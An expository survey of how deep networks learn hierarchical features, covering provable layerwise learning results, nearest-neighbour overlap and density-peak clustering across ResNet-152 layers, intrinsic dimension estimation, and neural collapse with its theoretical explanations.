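The formula for P* came from experiments and a rough calculation. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model from about m^L examples, times factors that grow more slowly than m^L in the setting analysed.

The procedure trains one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Each layer uses only the first group of symbols at its level and fits a linear rule to predict the label from it. One group is rarely enough to identify the class, so the layer learns approximate class probabilities. These are the same for synonyms, so they can identify the hidden symbol, and the next layer takes them as input. Before each linear rule, a fixed random nonlinear step maps different groups to vectors nearly at right angles,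 so the rule can treat each group separately.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every symbol has the same number of synonyms, and no string is ambiguous.
- No valid group of symbols is too rare.
- Groups that aren't synonyms have class probabilities that differ by at least a set amount.
- The network's designer knows s, so the layers group symbols exactly as the rules do.

Ren and colleagues showed that suitably random rules very likely produce the required difference in class probabilities when s, m and the vocabulary grow slowly with input length. The difference is smallest at the bottom level, so that level needs the most data, and each higher level needs about m times less than the one below it. This fits the earlier experiments, in which networks learned all levels at about the same training-set size. The theorem covers only deep networks, and the claim that shallow ones need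 exponentially more examples from this model remains a conjecture.

For a different family of functions, there is now a proof on both sides. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied sums of products of inputs that are each 1 or −1. With eight inputs, one such function is a weighted sum of three parts:

- x1x2 + x3x4 + x5x6 + x7x8
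- x1x2x3x4 + x5x6x7x8
- x1x2x3x4x5x6x7x8

A network can find the pairs first, multiply them to get the products of four, and then multiply those. Parity on eight inputs would consist only of the last product, so the network would have no easier parts to start from. The paper proves that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can learn these functions efficiently, while networks of any fixed depth can't even approximate them once the input is long enough. The negative result applies to networks of limited width with bounded weights and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. Both results assume that all inputs are equally likely.

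*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) proves that residual networks can learn complex labels in stages when the training data also includes the simpler labels they depend on. Every training example comes with a complete list of yes-or-no labels, from simple ones such as "curved line" to complex ones such as "leaf". The simplest must be polynomial threshold functions of the input, meaning that a polynomial of low degree is positive when the label applies and negative when it doesn't. Each of the others must be such a function of simpler labels. The training data doesn't need to indicate which labels are simple. The network's early layers learn the easiest ones, further layers push those predictions towards a clear yes or no, and the next labels then become easy to learn.

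If the polynomials' degree is fixed and their coefficients are not too large, the number of examples and the amount of computation needed grow only polynomially with the number of labels. The proof also uses an unusual loss function and fixed random weights inside each block. The most demanding assumption is that each example has all its labels, because a real dataset may label a photograph "dog" without adding "animal", "fur" or "curved line". Daniely notes that no one has yet proved whether gradient-based training succeeds when each example has only one of its labels.

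### Which features a layer finds first

These proofs show that staged learning is possible, but say less about which features a network will pick on real data. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, proposed an answer called Neural LoFi, based on a simplified form of training. The weights start very small, each layer's much smaller than those of the layer before, and training proceeds one layer at a time on squared error. Early on, the change in a unit's weights then depends mainly on two averages over the training set:

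u = average of y·z

C = average of y·z·zᵀ

Here z is the representation entering the layer, and y is the label, shifted so that its average is zero. z·zᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of activations in z. Training amplifies the unit's weights along the eigenvectors of C, the directions that multiplication by C only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The weights grow fastest along the eigenvectors that C stretches most, whether or not it also reverses them.

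In XOR, for example, each input can be written as 1 or −1, with y equal to 1 when the two inputs match and −1 when they differ. Then u is zero, because neither input alone predicts the label. C has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so its eigenvectors point along x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. The sum is 2 or −2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ, so a nonlinear function of the sum can compute the label. Both hidden units in the earlier XOR network also start from x1 + x2.

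The Neural LoFi algorithm turns this into a procedure that computes u and C, keeps the strongest directions, passes the result through a random nonlinear layer, and repeats. Dandi and colleagues proved that each direction kept from C gives the feature whose square correlates most strongly with the label, among features of a fixed complexity that are at right angles to those already chosen. They also proved that these features converge to a fixed set as the layers get wider, if the relevant eigenvalues are well separated. Both theorems are about the algorithm. Dandi and colleagues hypothesize that it also approximates what ordinary networks do, and they test this on CIFAR-10 images divided into animals and vehicles.

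A convolutional version of the algorithm learned colour and edge detectors directly from the pixels. One feature responded to edges in general at shallow depth and to more specific patterns after several layers, much as in the 2014 visualisations. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent when there was little data or there were few training steps, but gradient descent did better with more of both.

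Features should also appear in a predictable order, since a feature becomes detectable only when its correlation with the label exceeds the noise. In the CIFAR-10 tests, individual features emerged at training-set sizes close to those predicted. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this prediction for a similar algorithm on artificial data with normally distributed inputs. There, the number of examples needed to detect a feature is inversely proportional to the square of its strength, so a feature half as strong needs four times as many.

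### Training all layers at once

All of these learning results involve training one layer at a time, with earlier layers frozen. Ordinary end-to-end training updates every layer at each step, so a later layer can influence what an earlier one learns. This makes the mathematics much harder but also lets training correct early mistakes. A layerwise procedure can't revise earlier layers, so Ren and colleagues need each layer to get a clean signal from the label.

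Dandi and colleagues compared layerwise training with end-to-end training, in which all layers train together, in a network with four hidden layers. Under layerwise training, each layer's features moved towards those of Neural LoFi while that layer was being trained, then stayed roughly in place. These clear stages disappeared under end-to-end training, which needed less data and fewer training steps than layerwise training to overtake Neural LoFi.

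The best evidence that ordinary training also builds features in stages comes from the original experiments on the Random Hierarchy Model. Cagnetta and colleagues trained whole networks with standard stochastic gradient descent, and the networks still grouped synonyms level by level. The result depended on how the initial weights were scaled. When the scaling kept the internal features almost fixed during training, even deep networks with the right architecture lost their advantage.

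### Do images and text fit the assumptions?

Natural data violate some of the Random Hierarchy Model's assumptions. In the model, every valid group of symbols has exactly one parent, but a patch of brown fur could belong to a dog or a bear, and "bank" has several meanings. The model also fixes every part's position, while an eye in a photograph can shift by a few pixels without changing what the picture shows. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024) extends the model by making the informative parts sparse, to explain why good image networks are insensitive to small, smooth distortions.

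The requirement that small parts correlate with the label looks more realistic. If pixels in CIFAR-10 had no such correlation, Neural LoFi could not have found useful edge detectors there. Using 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms in their formula, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that the same dataset requires roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. This is a weak test because they chose the number of levels and synonyms for plausibility instead of measuring them, and tripling the number of synonyms multiplies the estimate by 27.

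The evidence for text is thinner. In the talk abstract *Towards a theory of deep learning for hierarchical and compositional data*, Cagnetta reports that the link between correlations and training-set size extends beyond artificial data. For models that learn without human labels, the link predicts how learning curves change with input length.

Daniely argues that human labelling makes a hierarchy likely, because people name wheels and windows as well as cars. The paper proves this for a simplified teacher whose labels are random majority votes over the units of a layered circuit, provided there are enough labels. It leaves open whether the labels on real datasets form such a hierarchy, which experiments would have to test.

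## How an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer

Most methods for comparing a new input with training data rely on distances, so they need more than linear separability. In the earlier example, a horizontal line separated two rows of points, one row per class, but every point's nearest neighbour was in the other row.

If the next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 100, a horizontal line still separates the classes, but every point's nearest neighbour now belongs to its own class. Weighted sums can therefore change which points are nearest neighbours without changing whether the classes are linearly separable. Every point can also share a class with its nearest neighbour even though no straight line separates the classes, as happens with a tight cluster of points at each corner of the XOR square.

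### Measuring neighbourhood overlap

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, scored each layer by how often neighbours share a class:

overlap(l) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/k) Σ_j A_ij(l) · S_ij

N is the number of examples. A_ij(l) is 1 if example j is one of the k nearest neighbours of example i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. S_ij is 1 if i and j have the same class, and 0 otherwise. Replacing S_ij with A_ij(m) gives the overlap between layers l and m, which is the average share of an example's k nearest neighbours that are the same at both layers.

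For example, a photograph of a cat might have these five nearest neighbours:

| Layer | Five nearest neighbours | Share that are cats |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | cat A, dog B, truck C, dog D, cat E | 0.4 |
| Later | cat A, cat F, cat G, dog B, cat H | 0.8 |

Only cat A and dog B appear at both layers, so the overlap between the layers for this photograph is also 0.4. The formula averages this overlap over all the examples.

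The chance level depends on the number of classes. Random neighbours give an overlap of about 0.1 with ten equally common classes and about 0.003 with 300.

### A late jump in ResNet-152

Doimo and colleagues took 90,000 ImageNet training photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes, and found the 30 nearest neighbours of each one at different layers of ResNet-152. They numbered the layers from 0 (the pixels) to 153 (the logits), which makes 152 the penultimate layer. Class overlap stayed close to zero for most of the network and was still only 0.10 at layer 142. It then climbed to 0.72 within about ten layers. Doimo's thesis fills in some of the steps:

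| Layer | 142 | 145 | 148 | 151 | 153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class overlap | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.83 |

An overlap of 0.10 is 30 times the chance level, so the neighbours at layer 142 carry some information about the class, but on average 27 of the 30 belong to other classes. The overlap also varied widely between photographs. At layer 151, some photographs had almost no neighbours of their own class, while others had almost only neighbours of their own class.

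The neighbourhoods also changed before the jump, but those changes did not group photographs by class. The first layer replaced about 80% of each photograph's neighbours. After that, each layer up to 142 replaced about 5%, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half. The next layer replaced 45%. A change in resolution may explain part of this, because the network shrinks its grids at this point and neighbourhoods also shifted at earlier shrinking steps.

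Doimo and colleagues found the same late rise in ten other convolutional networks, and using 10 or 100 neighbours instead of 30 made little difference. The dataset mattered more. When they trained ResNet-152 on handwritten digits, overlap was already 0.78 in the pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it rose more gradually than on ImageNet. The sharp jump may therefore occur only on datasets with many classes.

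### Why probes improve sooner

The accuracy of Doimo's linear probes, fitted to the same network and photographs, rose almost steadily on the 300 classes, without the jump seen in class overlap. Their accuracy at telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124, well before that jump.

A probe can use only the directions that matter for the class, whereas Euclidean distance counts every direction. In the original two rows of points, the class boundary depends only on height, but large horizontal gaps separate points of the same class. A layer may therefore contain a lot of class information that a nearest-neighbour search misses.

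Some of the gap between probes and neighbours, however, may come from how each method handled the grids. The probes received only the average of each grid, while the distances used every position in it and so also depended on where in the frame an object was. The network's own averaging step, just before the logits, replaced 39% of the neighbours according to the 2020 paper and 69% according to the thesis. This difference in method can't explain the jump between layers 142 and 151, because the distances used full grids at both.

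The gap was also smaller in a vision transformer trained on labelled images. Doimo used the extra row that feeds the final classifier, so neither method needed averaging. Class overlap reached about 0.4 by the middle of the 24 blocks, stayed near 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. Probe accuracy levelled off around block 18. So the convolutional networks in these tests typically had a long stretch of layers with useless neighbours, but not every image classifier does.

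### From one cloud to a tree of classes

Class overlap can't show groups that are broader than a class, such as animals. To find these, Doimo and colleagues looked for density peaks, which are places where the representations crowd together. They estimated the density around each photograph as

density_i = k / (N · ω_d · r_i^d)

where r_i is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, d is the number of dimensions the data effectively fill (discussed below), and ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A photograph is a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and isn't itself among the k nearest neighbours of a denser photograph. Every other photograph joins the group of its nearest denser neighbour. Two groups then merge if the dip in density between them is too shallow to rule out chance. The method doesn't use labels, so Doimo and colleagues could check afterwards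 what each group contained:

| Layer | Main groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | Light images and dark images |
| 34 | A single group |
| 97 | Mostly animals, and mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two groups, with 97% of the images |
| 145 | Smaller groups split off, such as arachnids, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 148 | Many more groups, including birds, ships and some single classes |
| 152 | Roughly one group per class |

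The early layers thus removed the split between light and dark images, which doesn't help with classification, and later layers built groups from the general to the specific. The final layer kept traces of this order. When Doimo and colleagues joined the final groups into a tree, starting with those separated by the shallowest dips, mammals formed one branch and other animals another, and similar dog breeds sat close together. The network's training labels didn't indicate which classes are related.

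The early split into animals and artefacts was fairly rough. It scored 0.22 at layer 142 on the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is a random grouping and 1 a perfect match. The final groups scored 0.55 against the 300 classes. The number of peaks depends on the settings. The original method gave four peaks at the pixels, two of them large, but Doimo found 49 there with a version that chooses k separately for each photograph.

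### Hubs

Each photograph has 30 neighbours, so the average photograph appears in 30 neighbourhoods. At layer 34, one photograph appeared in 75,663 of the 90,000 neighbourhoods. Such points are called hubs. Most hubs at this layer were very simple images, such as dots or blobs on a nearly uniform background.

Hubs arise easily in spaces with many dimensions. If 1,000 points each lie 1 unit from a centre, in directions at right angles to one another, any two of them are √2 (about 1.41) units apart. A point at the centre is 1 unit from each, so it is the nearest neighbour of all 1,000. Doimo and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at layer 34, with most photographs spread over something like the surface of a sphere and a few simple ones near the centre.

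This hub is a neighbour of 84% of the photographs, so finding it among an image's neighbours is almost no evidence that the two are alike. It would also distort a vote among neighbours by adding a vote for its own class in all of those cases, whatever the image showed. Anyone using neighbours from such a layer can check for hubs by counting how many neighbourhoods each stored example appears in.

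### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without losing much information. Points on a coiled wire have three coordinates in space, but their intrinsic dimension is one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which needs only the distances r1 and r2 from each point to its first and second nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant over these short distances, the ratio μ = r2/r1 follows a simple rule:

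P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

In more dimensions, a slightly larger radius takes in much more volume, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly farther away than the first. The value of d that best fits N observed ratios is

d = N / Σ_i ln(μ_i)

Ratios of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 give a dimension of 2.3, while 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 give 51. (A real estimate needs far more than three points.)

Ansuini and colleagues used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of representations in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In nearly all of them, the estimate rose through the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, around 20% to 40% of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer of ResNet-152, it was about 12, although that layer has 2,048 activations. In untrained networks, the estimate was flat across layers. *The Geometry of Meaning in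 Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall for the outputs of attention heads in vision transformers, regardless of how the models were trained.

By the rule above, the second neighbour is typically 6% farther away than the first when the estimated dimension is 12, but only 0.6% farther when it is 110. Around the peak, tiny differences in distance may therefore determine which training image is nearest.

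Among the networks that Ansuini and colleagues compared, those with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer also did better on new images. The correlation between this dimension and the test error was 0.94. But within one ResNet-152, Doimo found hardly any correlation between the dimension of a class and the network's accuracy on it.

The rise in the early layers can't be a real increase in dimension, however. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out that nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz functions, which can stretch the distance between any two inputs only by a limited factor. They proved that such functions can preserve or reduce the intrinsic dimension but never increase it. Ansuini and colleagues had already acknowledged that TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, and treated values above about 20 as lower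 bounds. But because the estimates rise where the true dimension can't, the bias must also vary between layers, so even the shape of the curve is unreliable as a measure of dimension.

The distances are still valid, and the warning about near-ties still applies. Schulte and Rügamer found that the TwoNN-style estimates closely follow how evenly the variance is spread across directions, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On this reading, early layers spread the differences between images over many directions and later layers concentrate them in fewer. The density estimates above also depend on d. An error in d doesn't change which photographs have the highest density, but it changes how deep the dips in density look, and so which groups merge.

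### Transformers trained without labels

Training without labels does not directly push a network to bring members of a class together, and where in the network this happens depends on the training task. Image-GPT was trained to predict an image's next pixel from the previous ones. Doimo found that Image-GPT's class overlap on ImageNet reached 0.35 at layer 20, close to the 0.37 at the output of AlexNet, an early classifier trained with labels. The overlap then fell to about zero by the end of Image-GPT.

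Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, compared a version of image-GPT with DINOv2, which learned to produce matching outputs for altered versions of the same image. They took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each showing two examples of one class, and put one member of each pair in set X and the other in set Y. For each photograph in X, they found its nearest neighbour in X and then asked how close the partners of those two photographs were in Y. If a black widow's nearest neighbour is a tarantula, for instance, the other black widow should also be close to the other tarantula. Their score, called information imbalance, is

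Δ = 2/(N − 1) · (average rank in Y)

where rank 1 means that the partner is the nearest of all. The score is close to 0 if neighbours in X predict neighbours in Y perfectly, and about 1 if they don't predict them at all.

| Model and layer | Information imbalance | Average rank out of 999 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, last layer | 0.35 | 175 |
| Image-GPT, 42% of the way through | 0.65 | 325 |
| Image-GPT, last layer | 0.85 | 425 |
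| Chance | 1 | 500 |

DINOv2's score improved up to the last layer, while image-GPT's was best before the middle. This fits their training, since the last layers of image-GPT have to predict pixels. Even DINOv2 reproduced these relations only loosely, since an average rank of 175 is far from the nearest few.

Comparing patches instead of whole images gives similar results for DINOv2. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) describes a test that used a nearest-neighbour rule to identify the object in each patch of a street scene. For buses, DINOv2's score (the overlap between the predicted and true areas, from 0 to 1) rose from 0.059 at layer 9 to 0.729 at layer 12. A supervised transformer improved slowly up to layer 8 and then levelled off. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches, performed poorly.

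### What early neighbours have in common

If early neighbours rarely share a class, they must be close for some other reason. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) looked for that reason in image-GPT, DINOv2 and two supervised classifiers (a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt). They scored images on edge density, colour warmth and texture roughness, then made three groups of 100 images for each feature, from the highest, middle and lowest scores. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one group with it, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Colour had a particularly strong influence.

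One example is a sporting dog on grass. Its nearest neighbours in the early layers were mostly other pictures with green backgrounds. In the middle layers they were four-legged mammals, and in the late layers they were dogs, often of the same breed, except in image-GPT. The two supervised classifiers grouped images less by colour and texture in their late layers, whereas DINOv2 still grouped them by colour and texture as well as by meaning.

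Early-layer neighbours are better for checking whether an image has unusual colours or textures than for checking its predicted class. A photograph of an unknown animal on a lawn may have ordinary neighbours at an early layer, while one of a familiar dog under strange lighting may not.

It is less clear how well these figures apply to new images. Doimo and colleagues measured overlap on photographs from the network's own training set, which the network had been directly trained to classify correctly. Even the probes' held-out photographs came from that set. High overlap on training images also doesn't guarantee accuracy on new ones. In Doimo's thesis, VGG-19 had a higher final overlap than the vision transformer (0.80 against 0.75), but classified only 74.2% of new images correctly, compared with 85% for the transformer. Mahaut and Baroni used images that the classifiers hadn't been trained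 on, but compared them only with one another. Neither study measured how often a new image's nearest training images share its class.

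## How variation within a class shrinks with depth

In many trained classifiers, the variation within each class shrinks relative to the gaps between classes as the data pass through the layers. In the penultimate layer, this variation can almost disappear, at least for the training images. Variances show how much closer members of a class lie to each other than to other images, while counting the nearest neighbours that share an image's class shows only whether they lie closer.

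### Spread within classes and between them

Take the representations of all training examples at one layer, with equally many examples in each of C classes. Let h be the representation of an example, μ_c the mean of its class, and μ_G the mean of all examples. The within-class and between-class covariances are

Σ_W = average over examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

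Σ_W and Σ_B are matrices with one row and one column per activation, and the trace of each is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of Σ_W, written W below, is the average squared distance from an example to its class mean. The trace of Σ_B, written B, is the average squared distance from a class mean to the overall mean.

Researchers compare the two covariances in two ways. One is the spread ratio, W/B. The other is Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†), where † marks a pseudo-inverse, a kind of inverse that also exists for tables without an ordinary one. This quantity, often called separation fuzziness, counts within-class variation only along directions in which the class means differ. The two rows of points from the earlier sections show how far apart the measures can be. One class has points at (0,1) and (10,1), the other at (0,0) and (10,0):

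| Layer | W | B | Spread ratio | Separation fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 |
| Second coordinate multiplied by 100 | 25 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0 |

The fuzziness is 0 in both cases because the points vary horizontally and the class means differ vertically. Fuzziness behaves like a linear probe, whereas the spread ratio is closer to what affects a nearest-neighbour search.

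### Neural collapse in the penultimate layer

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional networks on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. Four patterns, which they named neural collapse, grew stronger during this late phase:

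1. Examples of a class converge on their class mean, so Σ_W approaches zero.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles that are as wide as possible.
3. The weights that compute each class's logit line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answers become those of the nearest-class-mean rule, which picks the class whose mean is closest.

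The arrangement of the class means is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. For ten classes, one can be built by taking the ten vectors that each have a single 1 and nine 0s, and subtracting their average. Each vector then has one entry of 0.9 and nine of −0.1, so its squared length is 0.81 + 9 · 0.01 = 0.9. The dot product of two different vectors is 2 · (0.9 · −0.1) + 8 · 0.01 = −0.1, so the cosine between them is −0.1/0.9 = −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. This is the widest angle that can separate every pair of ten vectors equally, because the squared length of the sum of ten such unit vectors is 10 + 90 · cosine, which can't be negative. With C classes the lowest possible cosine is −1/(C − 1), so for ImageNet's 1,000 classes the angle is almost a right angle.

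In this arrangement, every class mean is equally far from every other, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck". In the ResNet-152 that Doimo and colleagues studied, similar dog breeds were still close together near the output, so the network had not reached this arrangement.

The nearest-class-mean rule follows from the other patterns. Once the weights line up with the class means, the logit of class c is a constant plus a multiple of (μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G). The squared distance to that class's mean is

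‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(μ_c − μ_G)·(h − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is too because the centred means are equally long. The class with the highest logit is therefore the one with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues also proved that the first two patterns imply the other two when the last layer is either the best linear classifier under squared error or the one with the widest margin.

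They also reported better test accuracy from the extra training, with a median gain of only about 0.35 percentage points. But on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet.

### Why the loss and weight decay favour collapse

The usual cross-entropy loss never reaches zero. Even when the network classifies every training image correctly, widening the gaps between the correct class's logit and the others lowers the loss further. Scaling up the weights would widen these gaps, but most training also uses weight decay, which penalises large weights or shrinks them a little at each step. The best solution therefore gets the widest gaps from weights of limited total size.

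Researchers usually analyse this with the unconstrained-features model, which treats the penultimate representation of each training example as a free variable and penalises its squared length. Replacing the representations of all the cats with their mean can't raise the average loss, because the logits are linear in the representation and the loss is convex in the logits. It also lowers the average squared length, unless the representations were already identical. The best solution therefore has no variation within a class. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) summarises other researchers' proofs that full collapse is the only global minimum of this model, for both the usual loss and squared error.

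Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, object that the model leaves out both the input data and the layers that process them. Its predictions stay the same even when the labels are shuffled at random. So it explains why a sufficiently flexible network would collapse its training examples, but not how it would represent a new photograph.

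### Collapse in the middle layers

*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) looks for the same patterns at every hidden layer of a six-layer fully connected network, VGG11 and ResNet18, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN), as well as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Separation fuzziness mostly fell in the early layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept spreading apart until the end. For digits and house numbers, the nearest-class-mean rule matched the network's final answer on the training images well before the last layer. For CIFAR-100, it did so only in the final layers, and training barely reduced the variation within the 100 classes.

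Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, studied fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on the same datasets apart from CIFAR-100. They measured W as a share of the total variance, W + B. In each network, this share stayed below about 0.2 (a spread ratio of 0.25) after a certain layer. From there on, the nearest-class-mean rule was about as accurate as the whole network. The angles between class means became nearly equal only in the deepest layers.

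The choice of 0.2 came from the same experiments, so the exact layer where collapse "begins" is not very informative. More importantly, all four datasets have ten classes, and the one dataset with 100 classes was the exception in Parker and colleagues' results. The evidence for collapse in the middle layers therefore comes mostly from datasets with small images and few classes.

### A similar factor at every layer

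He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed a simple rule for how the fuzziness D of the training data falls with depth:

D_l ≈ ρ^l · D_0

Each layer multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, which is below 1. If D starts at 100 and every layer halves it, ten layers leave 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Real factors can be much closer to 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818. At that rate, D halves about every 3.45 layers and takes about 35 layers to fall from 100 to 0.1.

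Log D fell almost linearly with layer number in networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers trained with three optimisers, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. A close fit is easier to get in the four-layer network, which gives only four points. The rule also appeared on CIFAR-10 and in AlexNet and VGG networks, somewhat less exactly. It took about 100 passes through the data to emerge in the 20-layer network, and it did not appear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training. In residual networks it held from block to block, but not from layer to layer. It did not seem to hold for the language model BERT.

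He and Su argue that equal factors also make a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Two layers with factors of 0.5 and 0.5 reduce D to 0.25 of its starting value, as do two layers with factors of 0.25 and 1. If every factor rises by 0.01, D falls to 0.260 of its starting value with the equal factors and 0.263 with the unequal ones. This comparison assumes the same error in every layer, which they admit is unlikely in practice.

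#### What theory predicts for linear networks

Wang and colleagues partly explained this shrinkage for networks made only of linear layers. They proved that, under certain conditions, each layer multiplies the spread ratio by roughly ε²/n^(1/L), where L is the number of layers and n the number of examples per class. Training stretches the few directions that carry class information and leaves the others at a smaller scale, ε. With 1,000 examples per class, six layers and ε = 0.4, each layer multiplies the ratio by about 0.05, up to a constant factor. Wang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the separation of the class means that increases linearly with depth.

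The proof assumes that the inputs are almost at right angles to each other and have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. It also assumes that the trained weights have a particular balanced, nearly low-rank form. Ordinary photographs don't meet the assumption about the inputs. But Wang and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ReLU in only the first three layers, and its four linear layers compressed the classes much as ReLU layers did.

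He and Su, however, call nonlinearity crucial, because linear steps leave separation fuzziness roughly unchanged. Both can be right, because Wang and colleagues measured the spread ratio instead of separation fuzziness. In the table above, multiplying one coordinate by 100 changed the spread ratio by a factor of 10,000 but left the fuzziness unchanged.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived the factor without assuming a form for the trained weights. In their theory the spread ratio again falls by the same factor at each layer. For wide networks, the total reduction depends on the number of layers L and the number of units per layer N only through τ = L/N:

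final spread ratio / initial spread ratio ≈ e^(−w), where w·e^w = a·τ·e^(Cτ)

The constant a depends on the number of examples per class, how distinct the classes are in the input, and the scale of the weights. For example, with five classes and a = 173, a network with 16 layers of 256 units has w = 2, and the spread ratio falls to 0.14 of its initial value. If the width doubles to 512, the ratio falls only to 0.23 of its initial value. If the depth doubles as well, it again falls to 0.14.

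The law requires that swapping two examples of a class, or two whole classes, leaves the table of similarities between inputs unchanged. Real samples meet this condition only approximately. In the first layers of trained linear networks, the spread ratio fell more slowly than predicted, but after that it fell by the predicted factor. The law doesn't cover ReLU networks.

#### When the layers share the work unevenly

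Variation does not always shrink by the same factor at each layer. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) trained networks on MNIST while varying how nonlinear the layers were and how much randomness the training had. The randomness came from wrong labels, a high learning rate, small batches, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. In strongly nonlinear networks with little randomness, most of the separation between classes happened in the last layers. More randomness spread the separation more evenly across layers, and a great deal of randomness shifted it to the early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way.

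A deep network can be compared to a row of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. Without friction, all the springs stretch equally. With friction, which stands for nonlinearity, each block absorbs some of the pull, so the stretch increases from one spring to the next toward the pulled end by the friction divided by the stiffness. Shaking the blocks, which stands for randomness in training, evens out the stretch. The analogy reproduces the measured curves well, but nobody has derived it from the equations of a network. Test accuracy was highest where the layers contributed about equally to reducing variation within classes, and this finding doesn't depend on the analogy.

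### Gradual shrinkage and the late jump on ImageNet

A steady decline in spread seems to conflict with the late jump in neighbourhood overlap, from 0.10 to 0.72 within about ten layers of ResNet-152, but the measurements differ in three ways. He and Su mostly used small images in ten classes, while Doimo and colleagues used ImageNet photographs in 300. He and Su's clearest results came from networks of 4 to 20 layers, far fewer than in ResNet-152. Finally, equal changes in spread can produce very different changes in overlap.

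A rough calculation shows how much this last difference can matter. Suppose that squared distances between photographs of the same class average 1, and that those between classes average 1 + B/W. Both vary around their averages along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. As in the ImageNet experiment, each photograph has 299 others of its class, 89,700 of other classes and 30 neighbours:

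| Spread ratio W/B | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class overlap | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The spread ratio halves at every step, but the overlap stays near zero before rising sharply. Photographs of other classes outnumber those of the same class by 300 to one, so the few that happen to be unusually close to a given photograph make up its nearest neighbours until the gap between the classes exceeds the random variation.

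Depth alone doesn't cause the jump, since overlap rose more gradually in a ResNet-152 trained on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues' results don't rule out that most of the reduction in within-class variation happened in the late layers of the ImageNet network. Settling this would require measuring both overlap and within-class variance in the same large network. A smooth fall in variance at the middle layers doesn't guarantee that the nearest neighbours found there are useful.

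### Is full collapse the best solution?

In 2023, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert proved that collapse at every layer is optimal in a deep version of the unconstrained-features model with two classes. A year later, they showed that it is no longer optimal with more classes and more layers, because weight decay favours arrangements that use fewer dimensions.

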